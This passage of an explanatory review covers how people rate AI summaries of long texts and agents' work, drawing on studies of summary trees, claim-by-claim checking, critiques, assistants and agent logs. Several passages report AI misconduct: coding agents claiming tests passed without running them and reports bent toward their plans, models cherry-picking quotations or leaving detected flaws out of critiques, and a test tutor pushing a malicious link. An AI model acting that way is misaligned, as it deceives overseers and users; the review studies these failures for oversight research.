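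Ought's staff wrote the claims and chose ones that suited small arguments, so the experiment provides little evidence about arbitrary claims. It is still evidence against the assumption that splitting a judgment makes it reliable. Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine accepted false claims that Ought examined, and a rater must notice what is missing to judge completeness.

### Merging against other ways of summarizing

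A model can also build a summary tree through prompting alone, without special training, which later researchers call hierarchical merging. *BooookScore* compared this method with incremental updating, in which the model reads a book in order and revises one running summary as it reads. GPT-4 summarized 100 recent books both ways, and readers marked 353 confusing spots in the merged summaries and 840 in the updated ones. Merging produced fewer errors of every type except contradictions, which were about equally common in both.

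When readers compared pairs of summaries directly, 54% preferred the merged one overall and 44% the updated one. But 83% found the updated summary more detailed, against 11% for the merged one, so merging seems to gain some of its smoothness by leaving out detail. Much like a rater near the top of a tree, these readers had not seen the books, so they could judge coherence but not faithfulness.

Merging also lost its advantage when the pieces were larger, because updating then took fewer rewrites and left fewer chances for error. When Claude 2 read 88,000 tokens at a time instead of 2,048, the share of sentences in its updated summaries without a coherence error rose from 79% to 91%, matching its merged summaries.

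Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tested something close to the alternative in Wu and colleagues' appendix, though for the model and not the rater. While merging, the model received selected passages from the source along with the summaries. They checked the claims in the resulting summaries of one novel against the book:

| Method | Claims correct |
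|---|---|
| Merging with summaries and source passages | 72.7% |
| One pass over the book, cut to fit | 60.0% |
| Plain merging | 59.1% |
| Merging with source passages only | 48.8% |

Access to the source helped only when the model kept the summaries too. Without them, it focused on casual dialogue and scene descriptions and missed larger events. One book is weak evidence, but an automatic comparison with expert-written summaries of 194 books also ranked plain merging below the version with both source and summaries and above the version with the source alone. Checking more books by hand is expensive. The *FABLES* (2024) project paid readers $5,200, or $200 a book, to check 3,158 claims from merged summaries of 26 books.

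Whether splitting helps at all depends on the task. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, express the share of the ideal score that a split system keeps as a product:

share kept = (kept after splitting) × (kept after combining) × (kept after errors on the pieces)

The first factor is how well a perfect combiner could do given perfect work on each piece. If that limit is low, better models will not fix the problem. For example, to find the second-smallest number in a long list split among workers, each worker must return its two smallest numbers, because returning only its second-smallest could lose the answer. A planner can work that out in advance for a list, but nobody knows what a worker summarizing part of a novel needs to return until they know how the book ends.

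Xu and colleagues found that, with models from 2024 and inputs of 128,000 tokens, splitting the input matched or beat the strongest single pass on summarization and question answering. It failed at identifying characters from dialogue, where the evidence is spread across pieces. Kim and Kim (2025), in *NexusSum*, also report gains of up to 30% from a staged pipeline for books and scripts, measured by similarity to reference summaries. A summary that follows the familiar outline of the plot can score well on such measures even if it contains a false statement. The case for splitting also weakens as models get better at reading long inputs in a single pass.

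### When the model can read the whole book

A model given the full text can identify the request in *Pride and Prejudice* as a request for a dance. It can also keep a clue in its summary because the solution is in its input. That input no longer shifts during training, because the book doesn't change.

Reading everything at once does not guarantee a complete summary. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, both since overtaken, to summarize 25 classics, once from the full text and once from memory. The same two models then judged which summaries were more complete. On average they chose the full-text summaries, but in some comparisons for *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo* they chose the ones from memory. Some of Gemini's full-text summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were incomplete, although it had not reached its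 output limit.

A model can also process a long text in pieces while keeping access to the original. In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), the text stays in storage outside the prompt, and the model writes code to search it and calls itself on selected parts. With GPT-5, this outperformed repeatedly compressing the text by a median of 26% across the tasks tested. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the experiment with two other models and found that letting those calls make further calls led to redundant work and broken output formats.

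If a model writes its summary from the whole book but the rater has time to read only a tree of summaries, judging the model's summary against that tree becomes harmful. Suppose the model correctly reports a slow build-up of resentment that the lower summaries left out. Those summaries don't support the statement, so a rater following this rule should prefer a response without it. Training would then push the model to report only what the rater's summaries support.

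The alternative from 2021 is now more practical because the model's short memory, its main technical obstacle, is gone. A tree of summaries could serve purely as a guide for the rater, with each summary linked to the pages it covers. Wu and colleagues noted that someone with the tree can trace an isolated fact back to the text. Broader claims are harder to trace. *LongNovel* (2026), a test of finding errors in summaries of novels, requires checking across chapters. A rater who can open the book still has to decide which pages to read, and if a model makes that choice, its omissions can mislead the rater.

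## Judging from excerpts and checking one claim at a time

A rater who has access to a book but no time to read it can use the response to help choose which pages to read. Each statement in a summary or an answer is about something specific, so a person or a search tool can look for the relevant passages. The rater then reads those passages and decides whether they support the statement. Unlike a summary tree, which divides the input into readable pieces, this method divides the response into individual statements.

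### From a response to a score

In *FABLES*, the project that paid readers to check merged summaries of 26 books, GPT-4 split each summary into a list of claims. Each claim has to make sense without the rest of the summary, so names replace pronouns. One summary of Rebecca Ross's novel *Divine Rivals* became 22 claims, including that Iris Winnow works at a newspaper called the *Oath Gazette*.

Next, someone finds the passages that bear on each claim. The rater reads the claim beside its passages and marks it as supported or not, sometimes with extra options for "partly" and "can't tell". The marks give the response a score:

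score = supported claims / claims checked

To produce a preference label, a developer can choose the response with the higher score or let the rater look over both sets of marks and make an overall choice.

Splitting a summary into claims loses very little of its text. In a sample of 20 summaries from *FABLES*, 3.8% of sentences had no matching claim, and most of those were generic. Splitting is more likely to lose the connections between claims. Readers complained about the order of events in 33% to 62% of summaries, depending on the model, and a rater who checks claims one at a time could mark every claim true without noticing that problem.

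### Agreement and accuracy

*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more and found that 73% included no human evaluation of the long summaries. In 37 of the 44 papers with human evaluation, raters gave a single judgment of each whole summary.

Krishna and colleagues compared rating whole summaries with judging them clause by clause, using 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. Three people marked each clause as faithful or not, and a summary's score was the share of faithful clauses. For the stories, the standard deviation between annotators' scores fell from 18.5 points out of 100 with whole-summary ratings to 6.8 with clause ratings. For the articles, it fell from 11.8 to 7.3, and from 11.7 to 9.3 when the summarizer could not copy long phrases.

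The comparison for stories is imperfect because the whole-summary ratings came from an earlier project with different annotators. Some of the improvement also comes from averaging, since a score that averages dozens of yes-or-no answers will vary less than a single overall impression, even if each answer is no more reliable. The lower variance is still useful for ranking summaries with few annotators.

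Raters can agree closely and still make the same mistakes. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) shows this with stories that mostly fit on one page. Three annotators judged 96 summaries sentence by sentence and agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.85 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Other ways of checking the same summaries then found real errors that this group had missed. One summary said the narrator dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day. In the story, the narrator asks a woman to be a valentine but by the end has killed her for her heart.

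The choice of raters matters at least as much as the procedure. When Subbiah and colleagues asked for one verdict per summary, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk called 97% of the summaries faithful, freelancers on Upwork 64%, and the researchers 45%. Careless raters can also mark errors that aren't there. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), crowd workers marked errors in short highlights based on longer descriptions. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, and when experts reviewed a sample of the marked phrases, slightly more than half contained no error. The researchers suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in the source marked it as wrong.

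### What an average hides

If every claim counts equally, a response with 19 true claims and one false one scores 95%, whether the false claim is about someone's hair colour or who committed a murder. Krishna and colleagues list equal weighting as a limitation, but they found no consistent way to decide which claims matter most across subjects.

People who rate a whole summary for faithfulness seem to average over its sentences, even when nobody asks them to. Researchers usually define a faithful summary as one with no unsupported sentence. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether human labels follow that rule on four existing datasets, mostly of short texts. They had five models judge each sentence separately. On two datasets, all five models' judgments correlated better with the human label for the whole summary when they were averaged than when they were combined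 by the strict rule. On the other two, this was true for three of the five models. The researchers then reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had judged unfaithful, in summaries that people had called faithful, and found that 61 were unfaithful. Marking each claim separately makes these errors harder to overlook.

The strict rule, however, magnifies raters' mistakes. If a rater wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, a flawless response with 20 claims passes only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. Mistaken rejections affect the average less, since each one lowers it by only five points.

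Checking fewer claims leaves more errors hidden. Krishna and colleagues scored each summary on a random half of its clauses and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking based on all clauses. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.78 and 0.89. At 0.89, about 94% of pairs of summaries keep the same order. The standard deviation between annotators rose by 30% to 40%. The summaries came from older models that made many mistakes, and the researchers warned that partial checking might not work when errors are rare.

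Simple counting shows why. Suppose a response makes n claims, m of them false, and a perfect rater checks k at random. The chance of missing every false claim is

C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 20 claims and 10 checks, a rater misses a single false claim half the time. If three are false, the rater misses all of them about 10.5% of the time. Halving the work therefore separates bad responses from good ones fairly well, but often fails to separate a good response from a perfect one.

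That second distinction is the one a developer needs once the policy is good. If a rater checks half the claims in a flawless response and half in a rival with one false claim among 20, the scores will tie half the time. If the rater then guesses, the label will be right 75% of the time, even though every individual check was correct. Krishna and colleagues gave each annotator a different random half, which helps because three annotators would all miss the false claim only one time in eight. But three half-checks take more work than one full check, which would always find the false claim.

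Raters may use their time better by choosing more carefully which claims to check. For a preference label, the natural choice is the points on which the two responses disagree. In *LongNovel*, annotators checked 204 summaries of novels by comparing a faulty summary with a sound one and consulting the source, and their agreement on which summaries contained errors was 0.902. But many of the errors had been planted by altering a correct summary, which made the differences easier to find than they would be between two independently written responses.

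### What one passage can settle

A single passage can show that a claim is true. If a summary says that Iris works at the *Oath Gazette*, a page showing her at her desk there is enough to confirm it, however long the novel is.

A passage cannot show that a summary includes everything important. It also cannot show that no other passage contradicts it, as with the apparent marriage proposal in *Pride and Prejudice*. Quotations in a debate and clips from a long video have the same limits.

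Invented events raise a related problem, because no passage can be quoted to show that something never happened. In one summary in *FABLES*, a character called Patricia confronts another called June about a manuscript. The reader objected that Patricia never does this. A rater who receives a few passages without a confrontation can't tell whether the model made up the scene or the search missed it. Raters who accept such claims will let fabrications through, but if they reject them, they will also penalize true claims whose evidence is hard to find.

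A reward based only on the share of supported claims would also teach the policy to say less. Five supported statements about a 400-page novel score 100%, and adding a sixth, riskier one cannot raise the score. Raters who make an overall choice can penalize a thin summary, but only for omissions they know about.

Raters can check completeness one point at a time if someone who has read the text first lists its important points. The rater then looks for each point in the response, which is short. An older evaluation method called Pyramid works roughly this way, but Krishna and colleagues note that it needs several human-written reference summaries. For a book, several people would have to read the whole text to write those summaries, although one list could be used for every response about that book.

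### Who finds the evidence

The slowest part of the work for annotators in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) was finding the relevant passages, so the researchers gave them a tool that highlights likely evidence. Krishna and colleagues had already tested whether such highlights help. They altered 50 clauses from story summaries to make them false, left another 50 unchanged, and asked annotators which were faithful.

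| Highlights in the story | Accuracy | Median time per clause (seconds) | Median time, first five clauses (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 41 | 116 |
| Chosen by a linking tool | 92% | 48 | 85 |
| Chosen by the researchers | 92% | 40 | 60 |

Highlights saved time only at the start, before the annotators knew the story. They made no difference to accuracy, probably because annotators in all three groups could read the full text of about 5,000 words. Three of the five annotators who answered a questionnaire said the highlights alone would not have been enough to judge from. They often had to search elsewhere, especially before marking a clause as wrong.

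A rater cannot read a whole novel to check a claim, so the quality of the search matters more. The best linking tool that Krishna and colleagues tried put the right sentence among its top three suggestions only 61% of the time. A strict rater who saw only those suggestions might reject up to four in ten true claims. Search tools have improved since 2023, but agreement among raters does not show whether a tool has missed evidence. In *LOOMSUM* (2026), three annotators gave identical ratings 69% to 75% of the time, but all three saw the same evidence, which a program had retrieved.

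Leaving the search to a knowledgeable rater does not guarantee accuracy either. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in long, model-written research reports about their own fields. The researchers hid test claims with known answers among them, four-fifths of which were unsupported. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly, so they must have misjudged about a quarter or more of the unsupported ones. They knew the reports contained tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. A single claim in such a report can take hours to verify because the evidence is spread over a whole research literature, so dividing the report into sentences removes little of the difficulty. Accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which the specialists reviewed objections raised by models.

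### When the model picks its own quotations

The easiest way to get evidence for a response is to have the model that wrote it supply the evidence. Two projects from 2021 and 2022 trained models to do this on the longest input of all, the web, which the models used to answer questions.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web, save extracts and write an answer that cites them. Raters compared two answers to the same question without doing any research of their own. They assessed how trustworthy each source was, marked how well the extracts supported each claim, and then chose the more useful answer. A comparison took about ten minutes, and raters agreed with one another 73% of the time, a rate similar to that for Reddit summaries.

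Raters could skip marking individual claims in most comparisons, and only their overall choice was used in training. Training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings as well did not noticeably improve it. Checking claims therefore helped the raters decide, but the reward model was not trained on which claim had decided the comparison. Raters preferred the finished system's answers 56% of the time over those of the people who had demonstrated the task, and a new group preferred them 69% of the time over the top-voted Reddit answers.

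Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind trained a system called GopherCite to back each answer with a word-for-word quotation (*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, 2022). Raters saw two answers, judged whether each was plausible and whether its quotation was enough to support it, then chose between them. The best versions gave plausible, adequately supported answers to 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations. When the system declined to answer the third of questions it was least sure about, those figures rose to 90% and 80% of the questions it did answer.

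The result was very different on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Raters found 59% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them, and quoted a description of *Fahrenheit 451*. The quotations are genuine, but their meaning depends on the surrounding text. A model working from a case file could similarly quote a witness whose story is later discredited.

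Both teams saw that their method rewards selective quotation. Nakano and colleagues wrote that it "incentivizes models to cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing". There was little evidence that this had already happened; the clearest sign was WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions. Nakano and colleagues expected more capable models to make the problem worse. Menick and colleagues added that no short quotation can support some true statements, such as that no US president was ever an AI researcher. Requiring a model to always quote something discourages such answers, even when they are right.

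GopherCite's reward model was deliberately given the same quotation as the rater and none of the surrounding document, so that both judged from the same evidence. The reward model therefore could not detect a misleading quotation by comparing it with its source. Both teams suggested having a second model look for evidence against the claim.

The ratings also suggest that supplied references draw attention away from completeness. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) asked experts to choose between answers in their own fields and explain their choices. They compared 50 of these explanations with 50 from WebGPT's raters. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times, compared with 20 for the raters, and gave completeness as a deciding reason 12 times, compared with 6. The comparison is rough because the two groups judged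 different questions, but it fits the idea that raters can't learn from a handful of extracts what an answer should have included.

### Readers who already know the book

The 14 annotators for *FABLES* could judge omissions because they had read the books for pleasure. The books, which included novels, were mostly published in 2023 or 2024, too recently for the models to have seen much about them. Each annotator checked five summaries of a book, one from each of five models, providing quotations as evidence and commenting on anything missing.

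Checking the claims took about 11 hours a book, not counting the time spent reading it. With roughly 120 claims per book, this came to more than five minutes a claim and over two hours a summary, including the time spent finding quotations. Wu and colleagues' raters needed about two minutes to give a preference label on a page of text. Checking cost $40 a summary, so a preference label based on checking two summaries would cost $80.

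A second reader marked 115 claims about two of the books and agreed with the first reader 91% of the time. Overall, annotators marked 247 of the 3,158 claims, or about 8%, as unfaithful.

| Model | Faithful claims | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Summaries criticized for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% | 65% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 81% |
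| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% | 85% |
| Mixtral | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% | 65% |

GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo are almost tied on faithful claims, but readers complained of omissions in many more of GPT-4 Turbo's summaries. Mixtral has the fewest faithful claims but did no worse than GPT-4 on omissions. A claim-by-claim score would not have shown either result. Ranking the models by how many of their summaries contain only faithful claims would also have changed the order. Only four summaries met that standard, two from GPT-3.5 Turbo and none from Claude 3 Opus. That is too few to say which model is better by that standard.

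Missing events were the most common omission, affecting 33% to 65% of summaries depending on the model. Between 17% and 39% lacked important details about characters, events or objects. GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral each left out a crucial character in 23% of their summaries. Readers also mentioned missing relationships and themes. These figures come from open-ended comments, so they probably understate the problem. At least a fifth of Claude 3 Opus's summaries gave too much weight to the ending, which checking one claim at a time would also miss.

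Excerpts often cannot stand in for the book, even when an independent, well-informed person chooses them. The researchers found that many of the quotations annotators supplied would not let someone who had not read the book judge the claim, partly because the quotations contained pronouns where the claim had names. Half of the unfaithful claims the researchers classified took indirect reasoning to refute. For claims about style, one annotator remarked, "an accurate citation would be the whole book".

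Models had the same trouble. The researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo to classify 723 claims about seven books as faithful or unfaithful, and 69 of the claims were unfaithful. They measured how well it found those 69 with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the model flags most of the unfaithful claims and few of the others. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.17 with no text, 0.25 with passages from a search tool, 0.26 with the annotators' quotations and 0.39 with the whole book. Claude 3 Opus did best, scoring 0.58 with the whole book, but the researchers still considered it too unreliable to replace people. Models have since become much better at reading long texts, and LongReward, a later training method, relies entirely on a model to check claims.

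## Critiques, summaries and assistants that a model writes for the rater

A model that is too unreliable to write labels alone may still help the person who writes them. It can write a critique that points out a flaw in a response, compile a report of evidence about the response, answer the rater's questions about the input, or summarize the input so the rater doesn't have to read it. In each case a single model helps the rater, with nobody arguing the other side.

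Some of these aids require more trust than others. If a model's critique is that a summary leaves out a murder in chapter 12, the rater can check that chapter. But a rater who reads a model's summary in place of a 400-page book can check it only against the book.

Many of the experiments with these aids used inputs of a few pages or less, and people could usually consult the source. Applying the results to a novel or a long case file requires extrapolation, which is better justified for some aids than for others.

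### Critiques

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) describes models trained to criticize summaries. The inputs were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, mostly under 2,048 tokens, so raters could read the whole text. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. One story is about a quiet king who does all the work himself and is named in the last words as "Minecraft Steve". The summary said the story was set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned the video game.

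A rater who checked the summary claim by claim would miss that omission, but a critique names the missing fact, and the rater can then look it up. Critiques are therefore one of the few aids that could help a rater judge whether a summary of a long input is complete.

Raters who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than raters working alone did, whether models or people had written the summaries. People had written some of the summaries to be misleading, and in those, raters with critiques found the deliberate flaw 50% more often.

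The number of model critiques that raters adopted roughly equaled the number of flaws that unaided raters found. If the total rose by only 50%, raters with critiques must have contributed about half as many flaws of their own as raters without them. The model may have listed the obvious flaws first, or the raters may have looked less hard once they had a list. Less searching would be worrying on a long input, since the rater's own search may be the only check on what the model missed.

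The method assumes that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. That is plausible when the critique gives the flaw's location, but less so when the complaint is that a summary misrepresents how reliable the narrator is, because a rater could confirm that only by reading much of the novel.

Saunders and colleagues also trained the same model to answer yes or no when asked whether a summary had any flaw. The model should have been able to mention in a critique any flaw it could detect this way. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the researchers found no clear sign that critiques were catching up with detection. The models apparently still left flaws they had detected out of their critiques, so a rater should not treat a lack of serious criticism as evidence that a response is good. The critique task also required the model to find fault even with a perfect answer, so a criticism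 does not prove that there is a flaw. A separate score estimated whether there was anything to criticize.

The rater still has to turn a longer list of flaws into a preference label. If the model lists four flaws in one response and two in the other, the rater must decide which matter most, and may be swayed by how much the model wrote about each response.

### Questions to an assistant

Participants in Bowman and colleagues' five-minute QuALITY test also had a chat assistant, and they relied on it to find the relevant information in a 5,000-word story.

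The experiment follows a design called sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021. The model is more capable than the participants, who cannot do the task reliably alone, but less capable than experts, who can. Participants try to get correct answers from the model without expert help, and the experts only grade the results. Bowman and colleagues used the existing gold answers in place of experts.

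Without help, people scored 49% on the stories. With the assistant, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant did by itself on both the stories and the exam questions, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. They could question the assistant about inconsistencies, ask for several answers to the same question, and combine the results with their own judgment.

The participants must therefore have caught some of the assistant's mistakes, even without time to read the story. But the result comes from four people, 100 questions and a model from 2022. A better model makes fewer mistakes, and those may be harder to notice.

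### Trusting the aid too much or too little

Over-reliance means accepting a model-written aid when it is wrong, where an unaided rater would have judged correctly. Under-reliance means judging wrongly even though the aid was right. Suppose raters judge 100 responses, and the aid is right about 80 of them:

| | Correct where the aid is right (of 80) | Correct where the aid is wrong (of 20) | Total correct |
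|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided raters | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Aided raters | 72 | 8 | 80 |

The aid helps overall, but it leaves eight mistakes from under-reliance, and over-reliance has cost six correct judgments. If the aid is right in a share p of cases and raters keep the same habits, their accuracy is

0.9 × p + 0.4 × (1 − p)

This equals the unaided 70% when p is 0.6. Below that, raters would do better without the aid. An aid can therefore help on an average item but do harm on the hard ones, where a developer is most likely to want a person's opinion.

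*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) studied such hard items. Raters judged whether single sentences from a chatbot's responses were factually accurate, and they could search the web. A model did the same by splitting each sentence into claims, searching for evidence, selecting quotations, and then giving its reasoning and a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed with the most common verdict as its confidence.

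On all 1,918 sentences, the model was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right about 60% of the time and unaided raters 69.3%. Separate groups of raters then saw different parts of the model's output.

| What raters saw | Effect where the model was right | Effect where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | None | None |
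| Search results and quotations | Better | None |
| Verdict | Better | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse |
| All of these and confidence | Better | Worse |

Search results with quotations raised overall accuracy to 73.3%, and no other form of help produced a significant gain. When the model was right, raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict were correct 84% to 86% of the time, compared with 79.3% for those who saw only the search results and quotations. But they lost this advantage on sentences the model got wrong, despite several warnings that its output could be misleading. Reports arguing for opposite verdicts had no measurable effect, whether the model was right or wrong.

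Good quotations may help even when the model draws the wrong conclusion from them, and raters who don't see the model's verdict have to reach their own. In a later round with the same pool of raters, however, quotations no longer helped on the uncertain sentences, and showing everything, including the verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy. By then, unaided individuals had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Companies that employ the same raters for months will probably see results closer to those of the later round.

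A factual claim about the world is also easier to check than a summary of a novel, because many web pages may state the same fact, while the decisive evidence for checking a summary may appear only once in the novel.

### Suggested answers and shared subtasks

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,886 items, ranging from brief factual questions to full QuALITY stories and records of agents' actions. Participants could consult the text and the web, and the interface encouraged them to finish each item within ten minutes. On the harder QuALITY questions, the model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, scored 80.6%, compared with 61.1% for the majority vote of up to three people.

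The researchers tested two aids on the items the model was least confident about. The first showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model's answer was right, but only 5.3 points, which was not significant, where it was wrong. People still adopted a suggestion 61% of the time when the model was wrong.

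Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but the averages do not show over-reliance as defined above, because people did no worse with the aid even where the model was wrong. Clearer evidence comes from 15 of 191 items, on which both suggestions were wrong and the majority changed from a correct answer to an incorrect one.

On the stories, under-reliance was more common. Across 30 QuALITY items, suggestions misled the majority on one and led it to the right answer on ten. On another seven, the majority answered wrongly although one of the suggestions was correct. Suggestions gave people something specific to look for in 5,000 words, but people often ignored them if they had already formed an opinion.

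With the second aid, the model left people only the subtasks it was unsure about, much as in Shi and colleagues' experiment, and then combined the answers. This did not help here either. Accuracy was 26.3%, compared with 28.4% for people alone. On QuALITY, the majority vote was correct on 10 of 16 items instead of 6. That score was largely due to the model, which also got 10 right alone and had left people only 0.5% of the subtasks on these stories.

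The method got none of the 17 items on recognizing deceptive behaviour right. In one conversation, an AI tutor discussing gardening tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The model split the conversation into ten subtasks on topics such as weeds and groundcover plants, but none covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. A rater who answers only the subtasks cannot correct that omission.

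### Fifty-five pages in ten minutes

The study closest to the problem of long inputs, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), is about debt collection. When someone does not respond to a lawsuit, a court can give the other side a default judgment, but it must first check that the filings meet certain legal requirements. The study used cases from the Superior Court of Los Angeles that averaged 55 pages. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on a case.

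The researchers recruited 66 law students and gave them 80 minutes of training. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each and the original filings open throughout. Some students also had an assistant based on GPT-4.1, which retrieved either 4 or 10 pages for each question and copied relevant quotations and tables. A program checked that the copied material appeared in the filings, and the model then used it to write a recommendation. These students saw the recommendation, the explanation and the quotations, with links to the pages they came from.

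| What the filings had to show | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, recent enough to sue | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the original lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Every later buyer of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
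| A sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Amount requested consistent with the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

On average, the assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 points and cut review time by 25.9%. It saved the most time on requirements where students had to search many pages for a particular fact. Students with the assistant also did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though the difference was not statistically significant. Even a small advantage over the assistant alone is unusual. According to Jain and colleagues, OpenAI's later critique model CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

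Most filings met most requirements, so much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. Unaided students were right only 41% of the time when they rejected a case over the date of last payment, while students with the assistant were right 57% of the time. Results on real defects were more mixed because there were few of them. Students with the assistant caught 17 of 18 cases with an inconsistent amount, compared with 11 without it, but 12 of 19 cases with a faulty address, compared with 13.

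Students who had the assistant sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation in cases that unaided students had judged correctly, but they caught most of its mistakes. Like the raters who were misled in the DeepMind experiment, they saw both a verdict and an explanation. The most likely reason they did better is that their assistant was right on 87% to 98% of judgments, compared with 60% in the DeepMind experiment. Links to the original pages probably helped too.

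The gold labels came from a majority vote of three research assistants, who spent an average of 14.1 minutes on a case. That is not much longer than the students had, so some gold labels may be wrong. The questions were also unusually suitable for this kind of help, because everyone knew in advance which facts to look for, unlike someone comparing two summaries of a novel.

A summary of the filings might have helped much less. Worledge and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints. Highlighting passages in the complaint cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while model-written summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

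### Records of an agent's work

Raters increasingly have to judge work done by agents. An agent may have visited dozens of web pages or run hundreds of commands, and its final answer can look right even if it made a mistake early on.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work, with 12 technology workers in each. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser. Participants could open the full record of its steps, with screenshots.

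One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common reason, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed the estimate, and none of the three arrived at the correct answer. Participants found the record repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else.

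The second study tested three shorter presentations. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognized this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each presentation was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The flowchart emphasized that process most and could hide a mistake in carrying out a step.

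For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the checklist, linked each item to the relevant part of the record, and compared this interface with the ordinary record. Participants could also use the web, with a suggested limit of five minutes per task. Accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary record and 77.1% with the new interface, a difference of two judgments out of 48.

The confidence figures show that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, a false positive rate of 46%. Accuracy improved with the new interface only because they no longer rejected two correct answers. They also found errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7, up from 3.64.

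The researchers wrote the checklist by hand, as a stand-in for one produced by software, and based it on the agent's own account. If that account wrongly listed a requirement as met, the requirement got a green check mark. This may be one reason people felt more confident in wrong answers.

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) measured how much coding agents leave out of their reports. They compared the agents' final messages with automatic logs of what the agents had done in 5,851 sessions with real developers. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, the reports referred to 9.4% of the actions.

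A report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log, so a low figure is not necessarily a fault. As a second measure, a model tried to reconstruct the log from the report alone, as a list of broad action types such as reading or writing files. Its average F1 score was 0.20. No human readers took part. The measure also counts every action, so an honest report that covers 40 file reads in one phrase would still score badly.

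False statements are a more serious problem for a rater than brevity. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log contained searches through test files and no command that ran the tests. When agents departed from their plans, their reports tended to describe something closer to the plan than to what they had done. A rater who reads only the plan and the report could therefore be reassured by how well they match.

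Having another model check the report did not solve this. When simple text matching could not settle whether the log supported a claim, a model judged it. The researchers then checked a sample of 99 of these claims by hand. The model had found support for 67% of them, but the human check found support for only 36%. These claims were harder than average, so neither figure gives the rate for reports in general. Most of the model's errors favoured the agent. It accepted 37 claims that the human check rejected, and rejected only 7 that the human check accepted.

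An aid can also reorganize the log without relying on the agent's account. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sorts a session into activities, each made up of a request, the agent's actions and its response. The software keeps the activities in order and separates the current task from earlier ones, so a reader can examine one activity closely and still see where it belongs in the session. It sorts without using a model, and every item remains linked to its source.

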